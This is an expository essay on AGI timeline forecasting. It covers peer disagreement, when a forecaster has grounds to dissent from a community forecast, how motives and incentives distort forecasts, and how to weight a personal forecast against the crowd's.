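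Philosophers have studied the simpler case of two peers, people who are equally well informed and equally good at judging the evidence. In David Christensen's example, two friends work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen and Adam Elga hold that each friend should then think the two answers about equally likely to be right, a position called the equal-weight view. Thomas Kelly replies that the evidence also matters. If the evidence supports 20%, and one peer says 20% and the other 80%, Kelly thinks the peer who read it correctly should change their estimate less than the other.

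Kelly's view is hard to use, because someone who misread the evidence also feels sure they read it correctly. It also gives less support for disagreeing with a crowd, since Kelly accepts that the agreement of many independent peers can outweigh one's own reading of the evidence. But AI forecasters share much of their evidence, so agreement among a thousand of them counts for far less than agreement among a thousand independent peers.

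### Lewis against Yudkowsky

The same dispute has a practical version. Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argues that people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other peer, and that in practice they should adopt the consensus of the relevant experts. Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, published the same month, argues that people can often tell where experts are failing and do better. One copy of Lewis's essay was posted under the name Thrasymachus, and a commenter there warns that Yudkowsky is criticizing more than this strong version of modesty.

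Lewis first argues from symmetry that peers who have heard all of each other's arguments and still disagree should average their estimates. If Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure, an outsider who knows nothing about trees should say 60%, and over thousands of trees would do better by averaging than by always siding with one of them. Adam and Beatrice should therefore say 60% too. If Adam then moves back towards 80% because of the shape of the leaves, he counts the leaves twice, since his 80% already included them. Yudkowsky objects that this rule makes people with good reasons discard them because people with bad reasons feel equally confident. That is true, but cranks also believe they are the ones with good reasons. The symmetry argument is sound for real peers who have exchanged all their arguments, which few forecasters have done with the community.

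Modesty also requires knowing who the experts are. Yudkowsky's best-known example is his view that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, for which he relied on economists who criticised the bank. Choosing those economists over the bank's own took some judgement about economics. Lewis concedes the difficulty with a similar case. In the early 1940s, explosives experts would probably have said that vastly more powerful explosives were not coming, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have disagreed. The same problem applies to AGI timelines, where AI researchers, economists, superforecasters and company staff can all claim the relevant expertise. When experts disagree and nobody can tell which group to trust, Lewis recommends having little confidence in any answer, which for a date means giving a wide distribution.

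Yudkowsky's other main premise is that incentives show where experts will fail. Share prices are hard to beat because anyone who spots an error can profit from it, whereas a central banker gains little from being right. Lewis responds, "How are you better?" Experts' poor incentives don't prove that their critic has better judgement, and the critic may share their biases. In Lewis's experience, even good contrarians are right more often than chance but less than half the time. Forecasters are poorly rewarded for accuracy on AGI questions, as explained earlier, but that alone doesn't show whether the forecast date is too early or too late.

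Another objection is that if everyone deferred to the crowd, the crowd would become less accurate. A comment on a forum copy of *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes an unpublished simulation in which people guess a cow's weight in turn, and each announces a weighted average of their own observation and the crowd's average so far. The more they defer, the more slowly the crowd's average approaches the true weight. By the comment's formula, if everyone after the first person weights the crowd's average at 80%, 100 people are about as accurate as five who guess independently.

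Lewis's remedy is to keep both an independent impression, based only on a person's own evidence and model, and an all-things-considered view, which also gives weight to other people's opinions. The independent impression is more useful to publish. Suppose Adam's impression is 80% and Beatrice's and Charlie's are both 40%, for an average of 53%. If Beatrice has already moved to 60% out of deference to Adam and publishes that instead, the average rises to 60%, because it counts Adam's opinion one and a half times. Some apparent disagreements with a community arise because a forecaster has published an independent impression. The forecaster may publish a date of 2029 and still plan their life around a later one.

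### Reasons a forecaster can offer

A dissenter might answer Lewis's question by pointing to information the community lacks, a better model of evidence that everyone has, or proof of a fault in the community's forecast. The dissenter may also be reading the forecasting question differently or starting from a different prior.

Private information is the strongest reason for disagreeing and the hardest to check. METR's staff had such information after spending weeks inside Anthropic. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed material that it said could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full access did not settle the matter. Lewis proposes testing private evidence by publishing it and seeing whether informed people change their views. Until then, people with private evidence should believe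 what they expect experts would believe after seeing it, while giving it somewhat less weight because people tend to overvalue their own discoveries.

METR's report partly passed this test, since the AI Futures Project moved its dates a long way. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made only minor changes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). He argues that staff at the AI companies had been saying the same thing publicly for months. Six weeks earlier, the published documentation for one of Anthropic's models had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Claims of private information usually fail because the community has already heard the information, at least in outline, and has either used it or decided not to believe it.

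The information must also be enough to explain the gap. LEAP's median date for AGI was 2050, which was 24 years away. If all AI progress doubled in speed and stayed at that speed, AGI would take 12 years instead and arrive in 2038. To reach 2027, a forecaster has to assume that progress keeps accelerating, and METR's measurement of the current pace can't establish that.

More often, the dissenter has seen the same evidence as everyone else but claims to have a better model of it. To support this claim, the forecaster should use the model, before the answers are known, to make predictions that differ from the community's. It also helps if the model shows where a disagreement comes from. When a reader asked why Kokotajlo's dates were earlier than Lifland's, the AI Futures Project could point to particular inputs, such as a time horizon that doubles every 4 months in one forecast and every 4.5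 months in the other. Extending a trend line isn't enough, because the community has seen the same chart. *METR Time Horizons* also gives a reason the trend might change. It reports that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, but predicts slower growth once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing power.

Most such claims fail because they rest on an argument the experts already know. Lewis gives the example of a student who learns in an introductory economics class that a minimum wage must destroy jobs, then finds that a poll of 38 leading economists was about evenly split. The economists know the argument, and they also know things the student doesn't. "Progress is exponential" and "benchmarks aren't real work" are arguments of this type, since every serious AI forecaster has heard both.

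Faults in an aggregate forecast, such as outdated predictions or strict resolution criteria, are valid reasons to disagree with it when the critic can show them in the data. Correcting these faults seldom moves the forecast date by more than a few years in either direction, and the faults don't support the critic's own date.

Dissenters often read the question differently from the community, which is easy to test by asking them to forecast on the community's exact wording. If the gap remains, different readings don't explain it. *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), another post by Mowshowitz, lists six events that people may mean by "timelines", from the development of a system with given abilities to the point after which human decisions no longer matter. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect AGI very soon but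 expect it to change the physical world slowly. Two people can therefore agree on a date for AGI and disagree by decades about when laboratories, factories and power stations will look different.

A different prior is the weakest reason to offer alone, because it can explain a gap of any size between two forecasts, in either direction. It is a stronger reason if the forecaster bases the prior on a class of past cases, such as earlier technologies that grew quickly, and can explain why that class is the right one. It fails when an opponent can name an equally natural class that supports the opposite conclusion.

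### Six questions for a dissenter

1. What would you forecast on the community's exact question?
2. What do you know or assume that separates you from the community, and had its members seen it when they last forecast?
3. If they had seen it, why didn't it persuade them?
4. How many years of the gap does it explain?
5. Which assumption, if it proved false, would bring you back to the community's date?
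6. What do you expect to see within a year that the community does not?

The last question matters most for AGI, because the date itself won't resolve for years.

### A case for automated AI research soon

The AI Futures Project expects AI to automate AI research within about a year, mainly because of trends in coding and in the pace of progress. As shown earlier, different definitions explain only part of the gap between its forecast and LEAP's.

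The group no longer relies mainly on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* says that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. Small disagreements about how the trend bends also produce very different dates. The group prefers to extrapolate coding uplift. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, estimated uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. Correcting for one unusually strong model lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo's figure is five months, partly out of deference to colleagues.

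Employees' estimates of their own speed are weak evidence, because programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought they were working faster when they were actually slower. Errors in these estimates affect the forecast less than one might expect. The table shows when uplift would reach 20, Kokotajlo's threshold for an automated coder, under more cautious inputs.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Excess doubles every 5 months | Excess doubles every 10 months |
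|---|---|---|
| 2 | Spring 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 1.2 | Spring 2029 | Early 2032 |

Even the most cautious inputs give a date long before 2050. Anyone who accepts LEAP's date must therefore doubt that the trend will continue, or that an automated coder would soon lead to AGI. The group also found it encouraging that methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave Kokotajlo similar dates. That agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be, because the same person chose the inputs for all three methods and they share an underlying model of AI progress.

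LEAP's panellists had seen the time-horizon chart by May but could not have seen METR's November report, so part of the group's reason for disagreeing is new information. Several well-informed people have seen all or most of this evidence and still expect automation later. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written before METR's report, Ryan Greenblatt gave slightly under 30% to full automation of AI research by the end of 2028. He expected AI to complete years-long software tasks by the end of 2026, but only where success is easy and cheap to check.

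Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, supports this objection with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the time horizons projected from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon on real work and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap of that size would not justify a distant date, because 33 times is about five doublings, which take only 20 months at Kokotajlo's rate of one every four months. Naam's finding that the gap grew between June and October is more damaging, because the extrapolation fails if real work keeps falling further behind. But four months is a short period for concluding that it will.

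Narayanan, a computer scientist who is sceptical of sudden change, objects to a different step. Anthropic has published a chart of how much of its research work AI handles, and the AI Futures Project extrapolates it to late 2027. Narayanan replies that automating tasks does not automatically speed up progress. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. People will keep doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks. METR's estimate partly answers this objection because it measures how fast models improve rather than how many tasks AI performs. But it doesn't show what will happen when the remaining human work becomes the bottleneck. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

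The case does well on the last of the six questions. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Hardly anyone on LEAP's panel would agree, so whether it arrives by the end of 2027 will be strong evidence for one side or the other, unless there is a deliberate slowdown.

### A case for decades

Erdil starts from the claim that benchmarks are poor proxies for economic usefulness. In April 2025, Erdil expected full automation of remote work in about 20 years. Patel reports that by November 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. Whether Erdil dissents, and in which direction, depends on the community. The 2040 date is about ten years later than Metaculus's date for general AI and ten years earlier than the median LEAP expert's date for AGI, although the three milestones differ.

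The claim about benchmarks has good support. In METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), an AI agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed human review. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) examines three benchmarks designed to resemble paid work and concludes that their tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could do a whole job.

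But the claim that benchmarks measure usefulness poorly doesn't imply that timelines are decades long, because it leaves the date uncertain in both directions. Someone can see a wide gap between test results and real work and still expect it to close quickly. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* reports a test of AI on tasks from the author's own job. Claude Code, asked to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model, produced a working page full of errors, yet the author gave AI a 50% chance of succeeding at the first attempt by late 2027.

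Erdil's date therefore has to come from other arguments, mainly that revenue growth will slow. Erdil points to internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s and has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation. This is a prior with a stated origin, as Hanson's argument requires. But it rests on one industry, and the community already knows about the dotcom crash. So far AI developers have not seen this slowdown. Kokotajlo and colleagues found in April 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was still growing about tenfold a year, though even Kokotajlo expects growth to slow soon to between five and seven times a year.

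A second argument concerns computing power. AI is billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at research tasks that require many steps. Erdil infers that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces. At about 10¹⁵ operations per second per brain, humanity's total is roughly 8 × 10²⁴, while NVIDIA's data-centre chips had about 4 × 10²¹ at the end of 2024. Erdil estimates that in 20 years the world could afford ten times humanity's total. But the chips needed only 11 doublings to match humanity, which would take until about 2035 if their total power doubled every year. The comparison also counts every human brain, although the argument concerns only people whose jobs can be done remotely. If they were a tenth of humanity, the chips would need about three fewer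 doublings.

Erdil's third argument is that AI can't greatly speed up its own development without more chips and data for experiments. Erdil admitted that the supporting arguments were "not very strong", and gave about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would become ten times faster within a decade without much growth in computing power. The effect METR found is much smaller than that, so it doesn't refute this forecast, but it does count against Erdil's broader doubts about an early acceleration.

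Erdil's reason for distrusting dates extrapolated from benchmarks holds up under the same questions, but the reason for preferring 2040 or 2045 is weaker. The assumed revenue slowdown matters most, because without it Erdil's method gives a date close to Metaculus's.

Erdil's predictions for 2027 don't separate the two views well. Patel reports that Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the large online store Steam and control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Someone who expects superintelligence that year would presumably expect those too. The two differ more clearly on whether an intelligence explosion before 2029 will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil gives this about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. The odds of Kokotajlo's view over Erdil's should rise by a factor of at least 2.5 if it happens and fall by a factor of at least 1.6 if it doesn't.

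## How motives distort disagreement and how to check for them

When readers can't check a forecaster's reasons, they often ask what the forecaster stands to gain. A chief executive who predicts AGI within three years may be trying to raise money, and a professor who predicts it in fifty may be defending a career of scepticism. Disagreement is motivated when people hold or state their views because of what they want, earn or get praised for, rather than because of evidence. Wanting an outcome can change what people believe, and rewards can change what they say in public. Selection can also change whose forecasts the public hears, even if every forecaster is honest. The remedy depends on the cause, since a bet may expose someone who doesn't believe their own forecast, but a sincere wishful thinker will accept it.

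### Wishful prediction

Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, point out that such figures don't prove wishful thinking. What voters know about a candidate can affect both their preference and their expectation, and some voters come to favour whoever they expect to win. Similarly, people may join an AI company because they already expect AGI soon.

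Krizan and Windschitl reviewed experiments that isolated the effect of desire by having researchers choose which outcome participants would want. Typically, participants learn what share of a deck is marked and that drawing a marked card will win or lose them money. They then predict whether they will draw one. Across 12 samples, wanting an outcome multiplied the odds of predicting it by 2.26, enough to raise the share of people predicting it from 40% to 60%. But when researchers asked for a probability or a confidence rating instead, the effect was almost exactly zero. In more realistic settings, such as contests between teams, wanting an outcome raised its stated probability by an average of only 0.2 standard deviations, and results were inconsistent across the five experiments.

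*The Desirability Bias In Predictions* suggests that people often judge likelihoods realistically, but when they have to guess an outcome, they lean toward the one they want. If so, a forecaster's wishes should distort a prediction like "AGI will arrive in 2030" more than a probability estimate like "there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2030".

Later experiments have strengthened the evidence for wishful prediction. *Not by desire alone* reports that researchers have found it when they assigned desires at random and when they offered $50 for accuracy. Massey et al. (2011) suggest that experience may help people tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones without reducing their optimism, because extra information also helps them justify the prediction they prefer.

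These experiments differ from AGI forecasting in two ways. Krizan and Windschitl argue that people restrain their wishful thinking when they know the outcome will show whether they were right, but people forecasting for 2050 have little such reason for restraint. The experiments also exclude outcomes that people can influence, because a runner who wants to win trains harder and so becomes more likely to win. The leader of an AI company is partly in the same position, since wanting AGI soon leads the company to spend more on building it.

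### Predicting AI within one's own lifetime

People are often accused of predicting that AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, named this pattern the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* recounts that the computer scientist Pattie Maes had collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers. The predicted dates matched the years in which the predictors would turn 70, but nobody kept the data.

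*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested the law on 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and the predictor's life expectancy could be estimated for 55 of those. Only 12 of the 55 dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over 60 years, about nine would have fallen in that ten-year window.

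AI Impacts used a different test on an edited version of the database. If the law held, older people would expect AI sooner, because they have fewer years left. The correlation between age and predicted waiting time was −0.017, practically zero. Many people do predict AI within their lifetimes, but an honest forecast of 20 years will usually fall within the forecaster's lifetime. AI Impacts adds that the law may still hold for mind copying, because it could directly save a person from death and human-level AI might not.

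Armstrong and Sotala found more support for another suspicion, that people always predict AI will arrive in about 20 years. That is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but late enough that the prediction probably won't fail during their career. About a third of the predicted dates (34 of 95) were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala call this weak evidence.

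Armstrong and Sotala (2012) mistakenly concluded that experts' predicted dates were indistinguishable from non-experts'. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had apparently misread a column of their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether the predictor was an expert, so the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions.

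| Predictors | Dates 10–25 years away | Dates over 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, but people who had chosen to work on AGI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did. This could be due to wishful thinking, better knowledge, or self-selection, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

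### Strategic forecasts

Forecasters may also publish a date they don't believe. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, model how two kinds of reward would change an honest forecast. In their model, all forecasters start with the same expectation, and each then receives some private evidence. Suppose everyone expects AGI in 2050, and one forecaster's private evidence, taken alone, points to 2030. The honest forecast is a weighted average of the two dates, in which the private evidence has the weight

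τ / (τ + ν),

where τ is the precision of the private evidence (one divided by its variance) and ν is the precision of the shared expectation. If the two are equally precise, the weight is one half and the honest forecast is 2040.

Now suppose many forecasters compete for a prize that goes to whoever comes closest. What a forecaster can expect to win is the chance of hitting the true date, divided by the number of rivals who would hit it too. Moving slightly away from the honest forecast barely lowers the chance of being right, because the probability curve is flat at its peak. But it does reduce the number of rivals, since they cluster around 2050. Each forecaster therefore gains by exaggerating their difference from the shared expectation. Once everyone does this, the weight on private evidence settles at

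(√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν.

A forecaster who wants to seem well informed has the opposite incentive. Suppose readers assume each forecast is honest, infer the private evidence behind it, and later compare that evidence with the outcome. The forecaster whose evidence points to 2030 expects 2040, so wants readers to think the evidence pointed to 2040. Someone with that evidence would honestly forecast 2045, so the forecaster publishes 2045. This forecast gives private evidence the square of the weight it would have in an honest forecast.

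| What the forecaster is rewarded for | Forecast if private evidence is as precise as the shared expectation | Forecast if it is a quarter as precise |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2040 | 2046 |
| Winning a contest | 2038 | 2042 |
| Seeming well informed, to trusting readers | 2045 | 2049 |

Both dissent and agreement can therefore be strategic. Contestants with weak evidence give it almost twice the weight it deserves, so an unusual date may come from little evidence and a strong wish to stand out. A forecaster with good evidence for an early date may also publish a date close to 2050 without copying anyone's median.

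Readers who know the rules of a contest can work backwards and remove the exaggeration. The distortion caused by concern for reputation is harder to undo. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that once readers expect forecasters to move their dates towards the shared expectation, forecasts can't convey everything forecasters know. In one version of the model, readers can learn only whether the forecaster's evidence was above or below the shared expectation.

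AGI forecasters build their reputations long before anyone knows the outcome, which favours bold forecasts. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite an earlier model by Prendergast and Stole in which observers never learn the outcome and people exaggerate to look talented. The studies of stock analysts' earnings forecasts that they cite also find exaggeration, not herding. Honest forecasting is the best strategy if the audience commits in advance to judging people by the size of their errors. Forecasts from a scored tournament are therefore better evidence of what people believe than forecasts from an interview, unless the tournament rewards only the winner.

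### Who gains from early and late dates

Ottaviani and Sørensen's main models leave out forecasters who care what others do with the forecast. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) adds this bias to the same framework. Many people who talk about AGI in public have this bias.

Leaders of AI companies can use early dates to attract investors and staff. AI safety campaigners need the public and their organisations' donors to feel urgency. On the other side, academics who have argued for years that current methods can't produce AGI would lose standing if it arrived soon. Some researchers also remember how funding collapsed after earlier waves of enthusiasm. Professional forecasters depend on a reputation for reliability, and clients are more likely to forgive a wrong date if it was conventional than if it was unusual.

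But it is easy to invent a motive for almost any date. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, charges that Open Philanthropy and its allies reached bad timelines by invalid reasoning, let those timelines control funding, and promoted them over saner views. He thinks the dates were too late, though a funder of AI safety work might be expected to prefer early ones. One commenter on the post recalls a private talk in 2018 whose hosts took short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality, because they feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important without convincing them that it was dangerous. If a motive can explain an early date, a late date and silence equally well, it is no evidence about which forecast is wrong.

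Selection can tilt a debate even when nobody has a motive to mislead. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a conference in Berkeley where many people expected AGI soon, while those who thought AI practically useless were less well represented. Suppose all researchers are sincere, 10% of them expect AGI before 2030, and that 10% are five times as likely as the rest to speak about it in public. They would then make up 36% of the speakers. The remedy is to survey people chosen for reasons other than their willingness to speak, as LEAP tries to do, rather than to discount each speaker for bias.

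### How company leaders' forecasts fared

Company leaders have given much earlier dates than LEAP's experts, whose median is 2050. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. That August, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AGI might be five to ten years away. All three leaders have much the same interest, but their dates differ by several years, so their interest can't be the only influence on the dates they give.

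AI company leaders have done badly when their forecasts are held to strict deadlines. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades 12 prominent predictions and had settled five by August. It marks Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 as missed, along with Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site is unsigned. It picks the "loudest" predictions, so its sample probably favours failures.

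Todd judges the leaders by how late their predictions came true, and finds them only a little too optimistic. Over the 18 months to October 2026, it was reasonable to assume that anything they promised in six months would take six to 18 months. They could still have been more accurate than a forecasting panel, because if something takes 12 months, a leader who predicts six is closer than a panel that predicts five years.

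Todd's rule is less useful for AGI. Multiplying Altman's four years by the same factor of one to three gives a range of 2029 to 2037, and nobody knows whether the factor holds for forecasts that long. Predictions about society may also be less accurate than predictions about ability. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, and Todd sees no large effect on employment so far.

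LEAP's results suggest that working in the industry doesn't distort forecasts much. The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts by computer scientists, economists, policy experts and industry staff in LEAP's first three surveys. Only 7.8% of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. However, only 20 panellists worked for the five leading AI companies, and people who agree to join a forecasting panel may be more careful than their colleagues.

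### How much a motive should count

A person's claim is weaker evidence when they have a motive to make it, because they might have made it whether or not it was true. Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance to AGI by 2032 and then hears someone say that it will, or will not, arrive by then. The table uses invented figures for three kinds of speaker.

| Speaker | Says "by 2032" if that is true | Says it if false | Reader's probability after "by 2032" | After "not by 2032" |
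|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| Gains from early dates | 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
| Always gives early dates | 100% | 100% | 30% | – |

A claim from the speaker who gains from early dates raises the reader's probability from 30% to 39%, much less than a claim from the speaker with no stake. A claim from the speaker who always gives early dates leaves it at 30%. No row justifies going below 30% because a self-interested person said AGI was near. Lifland at first discounted short timelines and later dropped much of that discount, which shows the risk of overcorrecting.

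All this applies to claims made without published evidence. If a company publishes a chart and its data, readers can check the calculation and judge it as they would anyone else's. A motive can still affect which charts the company publishes, so readers should ask what it left out. If it redacts relevant evidence, as Anthropic did with parts of METR's report, readers again have to take its conclusion partly on trust.

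A long enough forecasting record should replace guesses about motive. If milestones have consistently taken twice as long as a company's leaders predicted, readers can correct for that without knowing whether the cause was hope, salesmanship or poor judgment.

### Checks that apply to both sides

The most informative sign of honesty is a revision that goes against the speaker's own interest. In the table, "not by 2032" from the speaker who gains from early dates is as persuasive as the same words from someone with no stake. A company leader who postpones a date or a well-known sceptic who brings one forward deserves similar credit, and so does a group that has revised in both directions, as the AI Futures Project has. The revision earns this credit only if it is voluntary, which rules out a leader who promised AGI by 2025 and had no choice but to postpone it.

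Forecasters can also state in advance what would change their minds. Someone might write in January that if time horizons take more than eight months to double this year, they will add two years to their median estimate. By December, readers can see whether the condition was met and, if so, whether the forecaster changed the estimate as promised.

Another check is whether someone applies the same standard to welcome and unwelcome evidence. Anyone who accepts METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down but dismisses the speed-up that Anthropic's employees reported, or does the reverse, should be able to explain why without mentioning which result they prefer. For predictions by non-experts, Armstrong and Sotala similarly suggest asking whether the prediction would be as convincing if it came from Warren Buffett or the Archbishop of Canterbury.

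Bets make insincere forecasts expensive, but refusing a bet is weak evidence of insincerity. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 60% chance, but expects money to be worth half as much to them after AGI, because everyone will be rich or in danger. A $100 bet at even odds then has an expected gain of 0.6 × $50 = $30 and an expected loss of 0.4 × $100 = $40, so an honest believer would turn it down. The sceptic can fix this by paying the forecaster now and collecting a larger sum later if AGI doesn't come. Accepting a small bet is little proof of a wealthy person's sincerity, since they may treat the stake as advertising. Krizan and Windschitl suspect that people dislike betting on outcomes they don't want, which would discourage those who fear AGI most from betting that it will come.

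Forecasters can reduce the temptation to shade their forecasts by recommending policies they would support whether powerful AI arrived in 2030 or 2050. In *Import AI 405*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, expected powerful AI within a few years but was worried about promoting policies that would make sense only if that were true. Clark had until then favoured measures that would be useful on short or long timelines.

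Readers have motives too, and can ask themselves the same questions. Which date would I prefer, and what would I lose by admitting I was wrong? When did I last change my forecast because of evidence I didn't like? How did I find the forecasters I trust, and would I have heard of them if they had given a different date?

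## How to combine a personal model with the community forecast

A forecaster who has checked the reasons and motives on both sides and still disagrees with the community has two dates, their own and the community's, and needs one view to act on. It helps to write down the independent impression first, if possible before looking at the community's latest figure, and to record the all-things-considered view separately. Lifland and colleagues do something similar in their November update, where they list each model's prediction and give their all-things-considered forecasts separately.

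People who publish only their all-things-considered view hide most of their own evidence. Suppose a forecaster's impression is 2030 and the community forecast is 2050. The forecaster gives the impression a weight of 20% and publishes only the result, 2046. A reader who also wants to give this forecaster a weight of 20% then combines 2046 with 2050 and gets about 2049. The forecaster's own evidence now has a weight of 4%, a fifth of what the reader intended. The forecaster's record also becomes hard to judge, because if the published dates prove accurate, nobody can tell how much the community forecast contributed.

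### How much weight one forecaster deserves

In 1969 Bates and Granger worked out the best way to average two forecasts of the same number when both are right on average. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, set out the calculation. Let I be the individual's typical error, C the crowd's typical error, and r the correlation between their errors. If the individual gets weight w and the crowd gets the rest, the average squared error of the combination is

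w²I² + (1 − w)²C² + 2w(1 − w)rIC,

which is smallest when

w = (C² − rIC) / (I² + C² − 2rIC).

Suppose the individual's typical error is one and a half times the crowd's, so that I = 1.5 and C = 1.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the individual | Typical error with that weight | Typical error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| 0.67 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.15 |

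If an individual forecaster's errors are uncorrelated with the crowd's, a forecaster who is clearly worse than the crowd should still get almost a third of the weight, and the combined forecast is 17% more accurate than the crowd's alone. If the correlation is 0.5, the gain is only 2%, and weighting the two equally is less accurate than using the crowd's forecast alone.

The weight reaches zero when the correlation equals C/I, here 0.67. At that point, the individual makes all of the crowd's errors and adds some unrelated ones. Someone who reads the same benchmark charts and posts as everyone else is roughly in this position. Studying the same charts for longer may reduce the unrelated errors, but at best it reproduces the crowd's forecast. Forecasters deserve weight when they use evidence or methods that go wrong in different ways from the crowd's, such as their own measurements. *Forecast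 combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of fifty years of research, similarly concludes that combining forecasts is unlikely to help when they all rest on highly overlapping information.

When the correlation is above 0.67, the personal forecast's weight turns negative. At a correlation of 0.8 the weight is −24%, so combining a personal forecast of 2030 with a crowd forecast of 2050 would give 2055. A negative weight makes sense if the forecaster exaggerates the crowd's errors, but nobody knows the correlation for AGI forecasts well enough to justify one, so zero is a sensible minimum.

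Nobody can calculate I, C and r for AGI dates, since no such question has resolved. Forecasters have to estimate them from shorter-term questions or by judgement, which weakens the case for precise weights. Claeskens and colleagues show that estimating weights from data adds error, which is why a simple average often beats supposedly optimal weights. They also explain why it is usually better to leave out estimated correlations. That advice suits a set of comparable forecasts with a short record, but someone who shares most of the crowd's sources knows that the correlation is well above zero, and assuming zero would give their own forecast too much weight.

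Small mistakes in the weight have little effect on accuracy. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the forecaster gives their own forecast 31% of the weight instead of 14%, the typical error rises from 0.98 to 1.01. Overrating oneself does more damage. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) considers a person who overestimates their ability relative to an adviser's by a factor of three, measured by squared error. In the example above, that person would think they were slightly more accurate than the crowd and give their own forecast 57% of the weight. The typical error would be 0.96 if the errors were unrelated, still a little better than the crowd's forecast, but 1.13 if the correlation were 0.5, which is worse than copying the crowd.

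### How people weigh advice

People tend to give their own view too much weight. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that people discount advice relative to their own opinion. In the usual experiment, participants estimate a quantity, see an adviser's estimate and may then revise their own. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 39% of the way towards the advice, though moving halfway would be best for two equally good judges. They moved 32% if the adviser seemed poor and 48% if the adviser seemed good. The true figures may be lower, because some studies that found little use of advice seem to have gone unpublished.

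A forecaster who starts at 2030, sees a community date of 2050 and moves 39% of the way toward it ends up at 2038. With the errors assumed above, the formula gives 2044 if the errors are uncorrelated and 2047 if their correlation is 0.5.

One explanation is that people know their own reasons but not the adviser's. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, tested whether people give advice too little weight because they don't know enough about the adviser. Their 89 participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. One group had to learn each adviser's accuracy from feedback, and gave advice an average weight of 0.36. The other group was told its own accuracy and the adviser's in advance, and gave advice a weight of 0.35. The right average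 weight was about 0.5 for both groups. Participants in the first group who were paired with a more accurate adviser finished six percentage points below that adviser, so they would have done better by copying its answers. They also trusted advisers that sounded more confident, even when those advisers were no more accurate.

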